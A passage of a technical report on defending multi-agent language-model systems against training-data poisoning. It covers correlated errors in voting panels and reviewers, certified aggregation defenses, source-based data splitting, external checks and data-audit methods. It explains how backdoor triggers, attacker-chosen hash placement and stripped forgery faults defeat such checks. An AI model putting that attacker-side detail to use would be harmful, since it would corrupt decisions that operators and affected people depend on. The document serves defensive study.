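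These calculations assume the trigger appears by chance, but an attacker decides when it appears. A supplier that knows the delivery phrase can put it in every contract it sends. For those contracts, the vote fails 78% of the time at a transfer rate of 0.7, however rare the phrase was in the test data. An error correlation holds only for inputs like those used to measure it, and an attacker can choose different ones.

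*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies panels of language models used as judges. It distinguishes errors that coincide across all inputs from errors that coincide within a vulnerable subgroup. This analysis can help if the operator's data include the subgroup. For a backdoor, the subgroup is the inputs that contain the trigger, and ordinary test data may contain none of them.

An operator who chooses the group of agents with the lower measured error correlation can end up with the more dangerous group. Three agents from one poisoned pool might have a ρ of 0.1 on clean data, while three agents without a backdoor have a ρ of 0.4 because they struggle with the same hard cases.

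Rules that rely on agreement have the same problem. In Kota's experiment, all three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and those answers were right 97.87% of the time. Kota proposes accepting such answers automatically and sending the rest to people, which would save much work on ordinary questions. But if a trigger made all three models confidently give the same wrong answer, the system would accept it without human review.

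### A reviewer trained on the same data

When one agent checks another's work, an error goes undetected only if both fail. If the working agent errs on 5% of tasks and the reviewer independently misses 10% of errors, 0.5% of tasks end in an undetected error. If a trigger in 1% of tasks makes the agent err and the reviewer miss the error, the rate about triples to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 1.5%.

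Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula, which he takes from earlier work on software faults. Write b(x) for the chance that the working agent makes an error on task x, and t(x) for the chance that the reviewer misses it. If the two are independent on each particular task, the overall chance of an undetected error is

P = E[b] E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over tasks. Multiplying the agents' average failure rates gives only the first term. The covariance is positive when the tasks on which the agent tends to err are also those on which the reviewer tends to miss errors. Hard tasks can cause this, and so can shared training data.

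Ghanem argues that existing standards for independent checking do not account for shared training data. The software standard IEEE 1012 requires independence of technique, management and finance, but two firms can meet all three conditions while using models trained on the same public data. He proposes measuring how often a reviewer misses the working agent's errors and dividing that rate by how often it misses errors from an independent source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has tested his central claim, that models from one source fail together when they write, defend and attack the same software.

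His ratio is useful for ordinary blind spots but has the same weakness as ρ. In the example above, a trigger in one task per million would raise the ratio only from 1 to 1.0002.

If the backdoor transfers independently to the agent and the reviewer, each at rate s, both have it with probability s², which is 49% at a transfer rate of 0.7 and 16% at 0.4. If they are copies of one model, the probability is s, so the reviewer may add no protection. These figures assume that the same poison corrupts both jobs. Examples that teach an agent to approve a bad contract might not teach a reviewer to overlook that mistake, in which case the reviewer's transfer rate would be lower.

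Adding reviewers helps only if they contribute new evidence. *Odds Law* gives an example in which an answer has a 55% chance of being right, and each reviewer accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Passing one reviewer raises the chance to 83%, and passing five independent reviewers raises it to 99.92%. If the last four reviewers always repeat the first one's verdict, the chance stays at 83%.

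### Do layers of voting help?

Some designs arrange agents in a tree, where small groups vote and each group's decision becomes a vote at the next level. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) ask when such a tree beats a single agent that uses the same total compute, an outcome they call budgeted synergy.

They measure an agent's bias towards the truth, which is 0 for an agent that guesses between two answers and 1 for a perfect one. Each message preserves a fraction γ of the sender's bias. In each group, all members cast the same vote with probability ρ and otherwise vote independently. When the bias is small, each level of the tree multiplies it by about

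α = γ [ρ + (1 − ρ)g]

where g is the gain from an independent vote, equal to 1.5 for groups of three. If α is above 1, the tree amplifies a weak tendency towards the right answer until it reaches a limit. If α is 1 or less, a deep tree ends up guessing. Suppose messages preserve 80% of the bias. With independent votes in groups of three, α is 1.2 and the tree works. With a ρ of 0.5, α falls to 1.0 and the tree fails.

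Even a working tree may be a poor use of computing. In the model, a single agent's bias grows in proportion to its computing raised to some power β. Before it reaches its limit, a tree with groups of size b beats the single agent only if log α / log b is greater than β. With groups of three and perfect messages, this ratio is 0.37 for independent agents but only 0.20 when ρ is 0.5. Shared errors therefore make it more likely that one stronger agent would be a better use of the computing.

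The model is probably too optimistic about agents trained on a common pool, because its formula for trees understates the error left after averaging. If nine agents' errors all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another and messages lose no information, averaging all nine estimates directly leaves 56% of a single agent's error variance. For averaging three groups of three and then averaging the results, the tree formula gives only 44%. The groups are equal in size, so both methods produce the same average, and the tree formula should also give 56%.

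The figures differ because the tree formula reapplies the same ρ at each level, which implies a correlation of only 0.33 between agents in different groups. A backdoor learned from a common pool doesn't weaken between groups like this. If messages are perfect, the model predicts that a deep enough tree becomes almost always right for any ρ below 1, but a trigger that fools every agent makes every group vote wrongly at every level. Liu and colleagues tested the theory in simulations built on its assumptions and compared it with other researchers' published results, so their tests don't resolve this problem.

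### How much can many reports on one source reveal?

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, studies agents that report on the same evidence. (In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many.) If several reports derive only from one document, together they can't contain more information about the truth than the document does. More reports can still help up to that limit, because one agent may notice what another missed.

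Bara derives the limit on accuracy when errors follow a normal distribution. Let σ² be the variance of the document's own error, ν² the variance of an agent's error in reading it, and γ the correlation between different agents' reading errors. The variance of the best estimate can't fall below σ² + γν², however many agents read the document. In this model, the formula for the effective number of agents is exact and applies to the information in the reports as well as to their average.

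To test the theory, Bara had a small language model read invented memos about company revenue up to 32 times each. He combined the answers as though they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. It did so 94% of the time with one report but only 26% with 32, because the range had become much too narrow. The reading errors had a correlation of about 0.72. With Bara's estimates, the formula makes 32 reports worth only about 1.2 independent ones. When he accounted for the correlation, the range again contained the true revenue about 95% of the time.

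Bara also proves that agents' answers alone can't always show whether they are independent. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be the right answer, and two agents, each right 70% of the time, both answer "yes". If one copied the other, the chance that "yes" is right is still 70%. If they judged independently, it is 84.5%. The answers are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the answers can give the right probability in both.

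The experiment used one model and one kind of synthetic document, and the agents' shared source was a memo they read during the experiment, not training data. Bara's correction depends on errors measured on ordinary memos, so it would not account for a backdoor whose trigger those memos lacked.

### Can a vote tolerate a correlation of 0.99?

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) presents a far more optimistic view of voting. Its system breaks a job into small steps and has several cheap models vote on each one. The target is at most 3.4 failures per million steps, a manufacturing standard known as Six Sigma. The paper claims that eleven agents, each wrong 5% of the time, can meet this target even if their errors have a correlation of about 0.99.

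Their own formula contradicts the claim. It limits the failure rate of the vote to

P ≤ (1 − ρ) P_ind + ρp

where P_ind is the failure rate of the vote if errors are independent, about 5.8 per million for eleven agents. Substituting 0.99 for ρ gives 0.01 × 0.0000058 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 4.95%. That is almost the error rate of a single agent and nearly 15,000 times the target.

Patel and colleagues make the mistake when they solve the formula for ρ. The highest correlation that meets a target failure rate T is (T − P_ind)/(p − P_ind), but they use (p − T)/(p − P_ind), which equals 1 minus the correct value. For eleven agents the correct value is negative, because the vote's failure rate exceeds the target even when errors are independent. Elsewhere, the paper lists thirteen as the minimum number of agents at this error rate. Thirteen agents would meet the target only if ρ were no higher than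 about 0.00005.

Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. At that value, their formula gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the failure rate of thirteen agents, or about 4,000 failures per million, although they report achieving 3.4 per million. The true rate could be lower than the limit, but in that case the formula provides no evidence that the system is safe.

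The formula isn't a reliable limit. It holds for groups in which all agents share one vote with probability ρ and otherwise vote independently, but other groups with the same correlation can fail more often. For three agents with a ρ of 0.19, the formula gives a failure rate of 1.5%, while the hard-case group in the table above fails 2.6% of the time.

Patel and colleagues justify treating errors as independent by giving each run a different random seed and varying how randomly the model picks its words. These changes can make accidental errors differ between runs, but runs of the same model still use the same weights, including any backdoor in them. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct errors caused by a bias all the agents share.

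## Can agents be made more independent by training them on different data?

If the three contract reviewers had learned from separate datasets, a poisoned contract in one dataset could corrupt only one of them, and the other two could outvote it. An operator with a single pool of data can try to get the same effect by dividing it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed this into a method with a proven guarantee. The proof only limits how many votes an attacker can affect, and doesn't assume that the models err independently.

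### One example, one vote

The method, DPA for short, uses a hash function to turn each training example into a number, which assigns it to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder. The result depends only on the example, so inserting a new one can't move the others to different parts. The operator then trains one model on each part. Training has to be exactly repeatable, so the operator sorts the examples in each part and fixes the random seed. The k models vote on each new input, and a fixed ranking of the possible answers settles any tie.

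Inserting or deleting one example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. At worst that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If the leader has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result survives at least

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

insertions or deletions. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the leader. With more than two answers, the operator uses the rival that gives the smallest r.

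Suppose 50 contract reviewers are each trained on a separate part of the data, and 35 vote to refer a contract to a lawyer while 15 vote to approve it. Inserting ten contracts into the training data could bring the vote to 25 each. The result therefore holds for up to 10 insertions if ties go to "refer", but only 9 if ties go to "approve". Altering an existing training contract counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part.

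The guarantee also applies to data that may already be poisoned, which matters because an operator rarely knows whether the data is clean. If the pool contains at most nine planted contracts, removing them would not change the 35 to 15 decision, however ties are broken. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this covers backdoors too, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. The operator doesn't need to know what the trigger is, because the models vote on the contract with any trigger still in it. The decision may still be wrong, because most of the models may misread a hard clause even without poison.

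### What the guarantee costs

A vote among k models can't be guaranteed to withstand more than k/2 changes to the training data. Strong guarantees therefore require splitting the data into many parts, which leaves each model less to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured the resulting loss of accuracy on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

| Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that at least half of test images survive |
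|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |

Splitting the data into more parts weakened the typical guarantee here, because models trained on so little data disagreed too much for the winning answer to get a large lead in the vote. Handwritten digits are easier to learn. With 1,200 parts of about 50 images each, the vote was 96% accurate, and for half of the test images its answer was guaranteed to stay the same after 448 changes to the training data.

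Training the three reviewers on separate data can make each less accurate, which can cancel the benefit. When they shared poisoned data and each erred on 5% of ordinary contracts, a trigger in 1% of contracts raised the vote's failure rate to about 1.7%. Suppose separate data removes the backdoor but raises each reviewer's error rate to 8%. If their errors are independent, the vote then fails on 1.8% of contracts, slightly more than before. Separation reduces total failures only if each reviewer's error rate stays below about 7.8%. Separation may still be worthwhile at a higher error rate if the contracts with the trigger are the ones that could ruin the company.

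In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) obtained stronger guarantees without giving each model less data. They split the pool into kd smaller pieces and trained kd models, each on d pieces, so every model still used 1/k of the data. An inserted example now reaches d models, but some of those may already vote for the runner-up, and the attacker gains nothing from them. DPA's guarantee must be calculated as if every model the attacker reaches had voted for the leader.

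If the models that use each piece split 70 to 30, as in the 35 to 15 vote, the result survives 14 insertions instead of 10. Real gains are smaller because an attacker would target the pieces whose models most favour the leader. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, the share of test images classified correctly, with a guarantee that 10 changes to the training data would not alter the result, rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. This required training 1,600 models instead of 50.

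Other methods may not be able to guarantee much more robustness from the same amount of data. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if the conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible.

### Dividing recorded experience

For reinforcement learning, *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides the training data by trajectory, the record of one run through a task. It trains a separate policy on each part, and the policies vote on every action. An attacker who falsifies every state, action and reward in one trajectory can corrupt only one policy, provided the trajectory stays in the same part. COPA can guarantee that the chosen action in a given state will not change, or that the total reward will not fall below some bound. To find that bound, it explores every course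 the task could take if the attacker changed any votes it could influence. This requires an environment without randomness.

COPA can strengthen a decision by adding the votes from the last few time steps, which suits tasks where the right action seldom changes. This worked well in *Freeway*, a game about crossing a road, where dividing the data also made little difference to the score. In the Atari game *Breakout*, however, one wrong move as the ball approaches the paddle can lose the ball, and counting votes over four time steps cut the average score from 60 to 15. A policy trained on all the data averaged 98, though its scores varied so widely that the comparison is uncertain.

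COPA could tolerate changes to at most about 0.02% of 121,892 trajectories in any state in *Freeway*, and 0.01% of 209,049 in *Breakout*. These shares are small partly because Wu, Li and colleagues split the data for these games into at most 50 parts, which can't guarantee protection against more than 25 changes. The reward attack in the two-learner game needed far more tampering, so a guarantee of this size would not cover it. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes most guarantees against general poisoning as theoretical results for simplified settings.

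### Guarantees for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token influences those that follow. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes two guarantees. Stability means that a given number of changes to the training data can't alter the generated text at all. Validity means that those changes can't produce a particular harmful text.

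Guaranteeing validity can be much easier than guaranteeing that the output stays the same. Suppose 35 of 50 models choose one token, 15 choose another and none chooses a harmful third. Ten or eleven insertions can make the second token win, depending on how ties are broken. The harmful token needs 18 insertions, which would give it 18 votes and leave the leader with 17.

Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of agents calling software tools into 500 parts of 100 examples, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each part, and had the models vote on each tool call. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the vote produce a different valid tool call. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. A response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on one graphics processor, though running the models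 in parallel would remove most of the delay.

A guarantee of 249 is almost the maximum for 500 parts, so the models must have voted nearly unanimously on the median request. They probably agreed partly because they all started from the same pretrained model, and the guarantee doesn't cover that model's training data.

Stability guarantees were much weaker for longer answers. Ghitu and Wicker divided a dataset of human preferences into 20 parts, trained a model on each and let the models vote on each token. On average, this guaranteed that only about the first six tokens of an answer would stay the same after a single change to the data, and less than one token after nine changes.

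In another test, a practical attack altered 10% of the preference data, far more than splitting the data into 20 parts can guarantee against. In the case where it worked best, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time on a single model trained on all the data, but only 5.7% of the time on the vote of 20 models. Each model may have resisted because it saw fewer poisoned examples. But voting alone could also explain the drop, since it suppresses errors that most of the models don't make. Testing a vote of 20 models that were each trained on the whole poisoned dataset would help separate the two explanations.

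### What would happen to 250 poisoned documents?

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor. This suggests a similar gap between what separating agents' training data can guarantee and what it might achieve, though that is an inference, because the experiments did not divide a poisoned corpus among several models.

If a hash spreads 250 poisoned documents over k parts, each model is trained on about 250/k of them. With three parts that is about 83, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the backdoor in a model trained on a whole corpus. The backdoor might therefore not take hold in any of the three models, but this isn't certain, since the number of poisoned documents needed also depends on training settings such as the step size.

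An attacker who knows the hash function can also choose which part each poisoned document goes into, because a trivial edit changes the document's hash. If each model still needs 250 poisoned documents when it has less clean data, corrupting a majority would take 500 documents with three models (250 in two of the three parts) and 6,500 with 50 models (250 in 26 of the 50 parts).

The guarantee is far weaker, because a part counts as lost once it contains a single poisoned document, and 250 documents can reach 250 parts. Even a unanimous vote of three models is guaranteed against only one insertion. A guarantee against 250 insertions requires a unanimous vote from at least 500 models. Souly and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that text among 500 models would give each one 520 million tokens, enough at the same ratio for only 26 million parameters.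 An operator may therefore have no guarantee even where the attack would fail, and could get one only by using models too small for most work.

Splitting the data among agents also protects less against poison whose effect depends on its share of the data, as it did for the slant in *Phantom Transfer*. If 10% of a pool is poisoned, a random split leaves about 10% poison in every part.

### Splitting by source

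An operator can instead assign whole sources to parts, so that all the text from one website or all the contracts from one supplier go to the same model. COPA similarly keeps each trajectory together. DPA's proof still works if the hash depends only on the source's identity, but r is then the number of corrupted sources instead of the number of changed examples. The table applies this reasoning to 50 parts.

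| What the attacker does | Votes at risk if split by example | Votes at risk if split by source |
|---|---|---|
| Plants 250 different documents on one website | Up to 50 | 1 |
| Plants one document on each of 10 websites | Up to 10 | Up to 10 |
| Gets 30 websites to carry one identical document | 1 | Up to 30 |
| Gets 30 websites to carry slightly different copies | Up to 30 | Up to 30 |

Splitting the data by source works better against an attacker who controls one large source, while splitting by example works better against exact copies, because identical documents have the same hash and go to the same part. Neither method helps with near-duplicates on many sites unless the operator groups them before splitting. The operator also has to know which sources are independent, since one person can own 30 websites and several datasets may have copied the same archive.

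Splitting the training data by source may reduce accuracy more than a random split of the same size. A random part resembles the whole pool, but a model trained to review one supplier's contracts might never see the clauses that another supplier uses. If only one source covers a rare clause, the other models will outvote the one that learned it. These are deductions from how the methods work, and experiments would be needed to measure the losses.

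### What separate data leaves shared

Few organisations can train a capable language model from scratch on each part of their data, so the usual approach is to fine-tune copies of one pretrained model, as Ghitu and Wicker did. If that model contains a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, all 500 copies may vote for the planted answer, and that unanimous vote will look like the strongest possible guarantee.

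Levine and Feizi found that sharing some data between models can make their vote more accurate. In a variant of DPA, all the models learn common features from the unlabelled images and use separate data only for the labels. With 50 parts, the vote on CIFAR-10 was 91% accurate, compared with 70% when the models shared nothing. With 1,000 parts, it was still 89% accurate. But this variant protects only against false labels, because it assumes that nobody has tampered with the images.

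Synthetic data can undo the independence gained by splitting the training data. If one teacher model wrote all the training answers, every part reflects that teacher's tendencies, however the operator divides the data. Splitting by source would put all of that teacher's answers into one part, but only if the records name the teacher. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) proposes distilling from several teachers to reduce subliminal learning. This would help less if the teachers had all acquired the same bias from common pretraining data.

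Using models from different families avoids some shared causes of failure. A backdoor that one developer introduced during fine-tuning won't appear in another developer's model unless they share the fine-tuning data. But using different families offers little protection against a poisoned web page that both developers collected.

Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models as evidence that models share faults. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same kinds of mistake. This similarity could also arise because some code is hard to write safely. Ghanem suggests testing for shared data more directly by asking developers to disclose how much their corpora overlap, and by planting harmless markers in public sources to see which models learn them.

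### Checks that rely on other evidence

Compilers and tests can check an agent's code without a second agent. A compiler rejects a program that breaks the rules of the language, and a test compares the program's output with a known answer. Neither is trained on the data the agents share. They are also unaffected by details that can change a model's answer. Ghanem cites a study in which, in about one case in six, renaming parts of a program changed whether GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, classified the code as vulnerable.

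For the contract reviewers, a simple program could compare each contract with the company's standard terms and flag any that changes the liability section. The delivery phrase wouldn't affect the program, which ignores it. If the program catches 80% of the bad contracts that contain the trigger, failures from the trigger fall from 1% of all contracts to 0.2%. A supplier who knows the rule could put the liability clause in another section, so the company would need to check the whole text.

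These checks can catch faults that the agents miss, but only the kinds of fault the checks cover. In the coding-agent experiment, many programs made the same mistake about circles and still passed every initial test. Ghanem adds that checks that compare a program only with its specification cannot catch an error in the specification itself. Somebody has to check whether the specification describes what the users need.

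Original records can serve as evidence in the same way, because a reviewer that reads the source does not have to trust another agent's account of it. Wang and Mannby (2026) tested this in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* by planting forged records in a store of files about invented facts. Each forgery had two visible faults. It was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a reference line that all genuine records had.

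In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 accepted a false claim in 1 of 180 runs when it read the files itself, and in 75 when it had to rely on a report from a cheaper model. Only 96 of the cheaper model's 180 reports mentioned that the forgery had no provenance.

Wang and Mannby then compared ways of preventing the error, with 40 runs for each. Without a defence, the system gave the attacker's answer 15 times. A verifier that made the cheaper model quote the original record cut this to 3, and one that was only told the store might be unreliable cut it to 1. The difference between 3 and 1 could easily be due to chance, and Wang and Mannby conclude that quoting the record was not what made the defence work in this test. When the lead agent had to read the record itself, it made no errors.

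This experiment poisoned a store of records that agents read while they work, not their training data. A warning can make an agent examine a suspicious file more closely. But it may not help a reviewer that has learned from poisoned training data to treat a delivery phrase as a reason to approve, because the reviewer would judge the phrase with the same corrupted weights. A quotation from the original contract at least gives a person or an ordinary program something to check.

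To read the original record, an agent must also be able to identify it. When Opus 5 read the files itself, it accepted one kind of forged correction in 31 of 180 runs. After Wang and Mannby removed the forgery's two visible faults, the model accepted it in 175.

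## What can an audit of the training data find?

A data audit tries to find poisoned examples so that the operator can remove them. Training agents separately and adding outside checks both leave those examples in the pool, where they can reach the next agent trained on it. Some audits search a dataset when nothing has visibly gone wrong, while others start from an agent's error and look for the training examples that caused it.

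### What the methods compute

The simplest audits count how often words and phrases appear with each label. Suppose the reviewers' dataset holds 30,000 contracts, 80% of them labelled "approve", and the delivery phrase occurs only in 300 planted contracts, all labelled "approve". If the phrase were unrelated to the label, the chance of all 300 being approved would be 0.8³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁹, so the phrase stands out. Rarer phrases are harder to judge. A phrase that is unrelated to the label and occurs in 20 contracts has a 1.2% chance of appearing only in approved ones, so among a million such phrases, nearly 12,000 would look suspicious by chance. Other phrases would look suspicious for an innocent reason, such as coming from a standard form that lawyers always approve.

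Outlier tests represent each example as a list of numbers, usually the activations it produces inside a trained model, and flag examples that lie far from the rest. Clean-label poisons are hard to find this way because they tend to lie close to unpoisoned examples. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) tried two such tests on clean-label image poisons. The tests found 43 to 80% of the poisons (the recall), and only 35 to 58% of the images they flagged were poisons (the precision).

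Activation clustering splits the activations of all examples with one label into two groups. If a model approves honest contracts on their merits and planted ones because they contain a certain phrase, the planted contracts may form a small, separate group. But honest contracts can also split in two, perhaps into leases and purchase orders, so somebody has to read the contracts in the smaller group.

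The method of spectral signatures looks for the direction in which the activations vary most. Write hᵢ for the activations of example i, h̄ for their average and v for that leading direction, a vector of length 1. The score of example i is

[(hᵢ − h̄) · v]²

and the operator removes the examples with the highest scores. Suppose honest activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and poisoning displaces a share ε of the examples by a distance d. The displacement adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along its own direction. With 5% of the data poisoned and a displacement of 5, the variance there rises to 2.19, so v points towards the poisons. Their average score is then about 24, compared with about 1 for honest examples. If only 250 examples in a billion are poisoned, the displacement would have to be 2,000 to add even 1 to the variance.

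Shan and colleagues tested spectral signatures on several backdoors in image classifiers and one in a malware classifier. Precision was 93 to 96% and recall 90 to 94% against simple digital triggers with 10% of the data poisoned. Precision was 2% and recall 15% against the malware classifier's backdoor, which was clean-label.

A language model can also read each training example and rate how suspicious it looks. This needs no access to the trained agent's activations, but it works only if the fault is visible in the text. It is also expensive at scale. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) estimates a cost of $500 for judging 378,341 training examples. At the same price per example, a billion documents would cost about $1.3 million.

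### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let gₚ be the gradient of the loss on a training example and gₜ, as before, the gradient for the wrong answer to the target. The influence of the example is

I = −gₜᵀ H⁻¹ gₚ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. It records how the slope for each weight changes as any other weight moves. If the example receives a small extra weight ε, the loss on the target changes by about εI, so a strongly negative influence marks an example that supports the error. Replacing H⁻¹ with the step size η gives the earlier formula for a single training step. Including H⁻¹ allows for the other examples pulling the weights back until training settles again.

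The Hessian has one entry for each pair of weights, so for a model with 7 billion weights it has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries and would take up roughly 100 million terabytes at two bytes per entry. Practical methods approximate its effect without writing out the matrix. They still need a gradient for every training example, and for a model of this size each gradient takes up 14 gigabytes unless compressed. Shan and colleagues ran a calculation for an image classifier trained on 1.3 million pictures and stopped it after 15 days on four graphics processors.

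These scores can mislead even when they are calculated accurately. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used an image classifier simple enough for influence to be calculated accurately. The ranking of examples by the effect of one training step had almost no correlation with the ranking given by the inverse Hessian. The first method measures an immediate change, while the second measures the change after the model has settled. Rankings also depended on whether the researchers measured the model's loss or its raw score for an answer. An auditor therefore has to choose a measure that matches the failure under investigation.

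### Tracing an error back to its source

Influence functions score one example at a time, but poisoned examples usually work as a group. If 250 documents have planted a backdoor, deleting one of them changes almost nothing. Shan and colleagues therefore search for groups of examples. Their method starts from an observed failure and needs the failing input, the model and all of its training data.

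The method first estimates how each training example affects the model's weights and uses these estimates to split the data into two clusters. It then trains the model further to make it approximately forget one cluster, and runs the failing input again. If the model makes the error as confidently as before, that cluster did not cause the error, and the method discards it. The method repeats this process on the remaining data until it finds no more clusters to discard.

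In one test on CIFAR-10, the model's loss on the attacker's wrong answer was 0.09. Forgetting a clean cluster reduced it to 0.02, so the model became slightly more confident in that answer. Forgetting a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91, which means the error had almost disappeared. Precision in this test was 99.5% and recall was 98.9%. Since 10% of the 50,000 images were poisoned, those figures imply about 25 false positives among the 45,000 clean images, a rate of roughly 0.06%.

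Clean-label poisons were only slightly harder to trace. For those developed by Geiping and colleagues, recall was about 97 to 98% and precision was above 99%. In a separate test on a face-recognition attack, the poisoned images that the method missed contributed little to the attack's success. When Shan and colleagues removed them, the success rate fell by 0.08% on average, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned images at random.

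These results cover image and malware classifiers, and the method assumes at most half of the data is poisoned. Scaling it to a language model trained on a web corpus would be much harder, because each round of forgetting also trains on the data the model is supposed to keep. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to joint training, where participants train one model without pooling their data, and try to identify who poisoned it.

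If all three contract reviewers make the same error, an operator can trace it to training examples separately for each reviewer and begin with the examples that all three searches flag. This would remove some accidental flags, but all three searches may still flag an honest contract that closely resembles the one the reviewers got wrong.

### How well do the methods work on language models?

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several attribution methods on fine-tuned language models. In one experiment, 250 of 5,000 training examples contained a trigger word that changed the sentiment of the answer. Given a prompt that set off the backdoor, each method ranked the training examples by how responsible they seemed for the model's answer.

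Only 4 to 6% of the top 250 examples in the influence-function ranking were poisons. Flagging those 250 gives true-positive and false-positive rates of about 5% each, no better than a random ranking. At the same cut-off, the researchers' own method, RepT, had a true-positive rate of at least 99.7% and a false-positive rate below 0.02%. RepT compares examples by the model's internal representation of the prompt and by how that representation would have to change to produce the start of the answer. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, RepT took 22 minutes, compared with 20 hours for influence functions.

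The near-perfect score comes from the method's own developers, who used a dataset where every poison carried the same visible word and the auditor already had a prompt containing it. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for comparing attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) report weaker results, although they did not test RepT. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones and scored methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. On an 8-billion-parameter model, LESS, a method that compares gradients, scored 0.63. When the ordinary data included safe refusals of harmful requests, its score fell to 0.37 because it confused the refusals with the unsafe answers they resembled.

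The score of WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, barely changed, falling from 0.83 to 0.82. But any reader can see that a text is unsafe, and a disguised poison may contain nothing that such a classifier can recognise. Strong results on toxic examples therefore don't show that a language-model judge can find clean-label poisons.

Xiao and Aranguri studied a fault that nobody had planted. OLMo 2, an open language model, refused certain harmful requests but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. The developers had trained it on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. A pool of 20 language models had written the answers, and one of the 20, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had also graded them. In some pairs, the harmful answer was wrongly marked as better.

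To find them, Xiao and Aranguri calculated the difference in the model's activations between complying and refusing, then looked for training pairs with a similar difference between the preferred and the rejected answer. They checked the result by retraining the model without the highest-ranked pairs. Before retraining, the model gave harmful answers to 7.6% of the test requests.

| How the pairs were ranked | Harmful answers after removing 3,000 pairs | After removing 30,000 pairs |
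|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Activation differences | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| Language-model judge | 3.5% | 3.6% |

The best method depended on how much data the auditor was willing to remove. Chance also affects these figures, since removing 12,000 random pairs raised the rate to 8.2%. But all three methods found many of the responsible pairs, and removing them did little harm to the model's scores in mathematics and following instructions. Retraining showed that the flagged data contributed to the fault, which is stronger evidence than a ranking alone.

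Other recent evaluations report much higher false-positive rates. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for image-text data that removed 5% of a clean dataset. The filter compares several features of each example, but agreement between features did not prevent false alarms, since it removed 43% of the clean examples that ranked high on at least three. For documents that a model looks up while answering, *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports a true-positive rate above 90% on nearly all the models tested. Different settings could keep the false-positive rate below 10%. Those documents are not training data, so the figures are only a rough guide to what an audit of a training corpus could achieve.

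### Why most flags can be wrong

When poisoned documents are rare, a detector with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A detector that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones would flag about 248 poisoned documents and a million clean ones. About one in 4,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. The table compares this case with three others.

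| Poisons in the pool | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Poisons flagged | Clean examples flagged | Share of flags that are poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 in a billion | 99% | 0.1% | 248 | 1 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| 250 in a billion | 99% | 5% | 248 | 50 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| 250 in a billion | 6% | 0.1% | 15 | 1 million | 1 in 67,000 |
| 300 in 30,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 297 | 30 | 9 in 10 |

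At one minute per document, one person would need about eight working years to read a million flagged documents, and might still not recognise a clean-label poison. Manual investigation is therefore impractical for the billion-document corpus. In the contract dataset, the same detector would produce only 327 flags, most of them correct, and a lawyer could check them in a few days.

Automatic removal is far more practical for the large corpus. Deleting every flagged document would remove 0.1% of the data and leave two or three poisoned documents. But the loss may be uneven, because a detector that flags anything unusual could remove much of the text in a rare language or on a specialised subject.

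Removal can be useful at detection rates well below 99%. Catching 60% of the 250 poisoned documents might be enough, since it would leave 100, too few for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But 100 could be enough under different training settings, and a larger attack could leave more than that.

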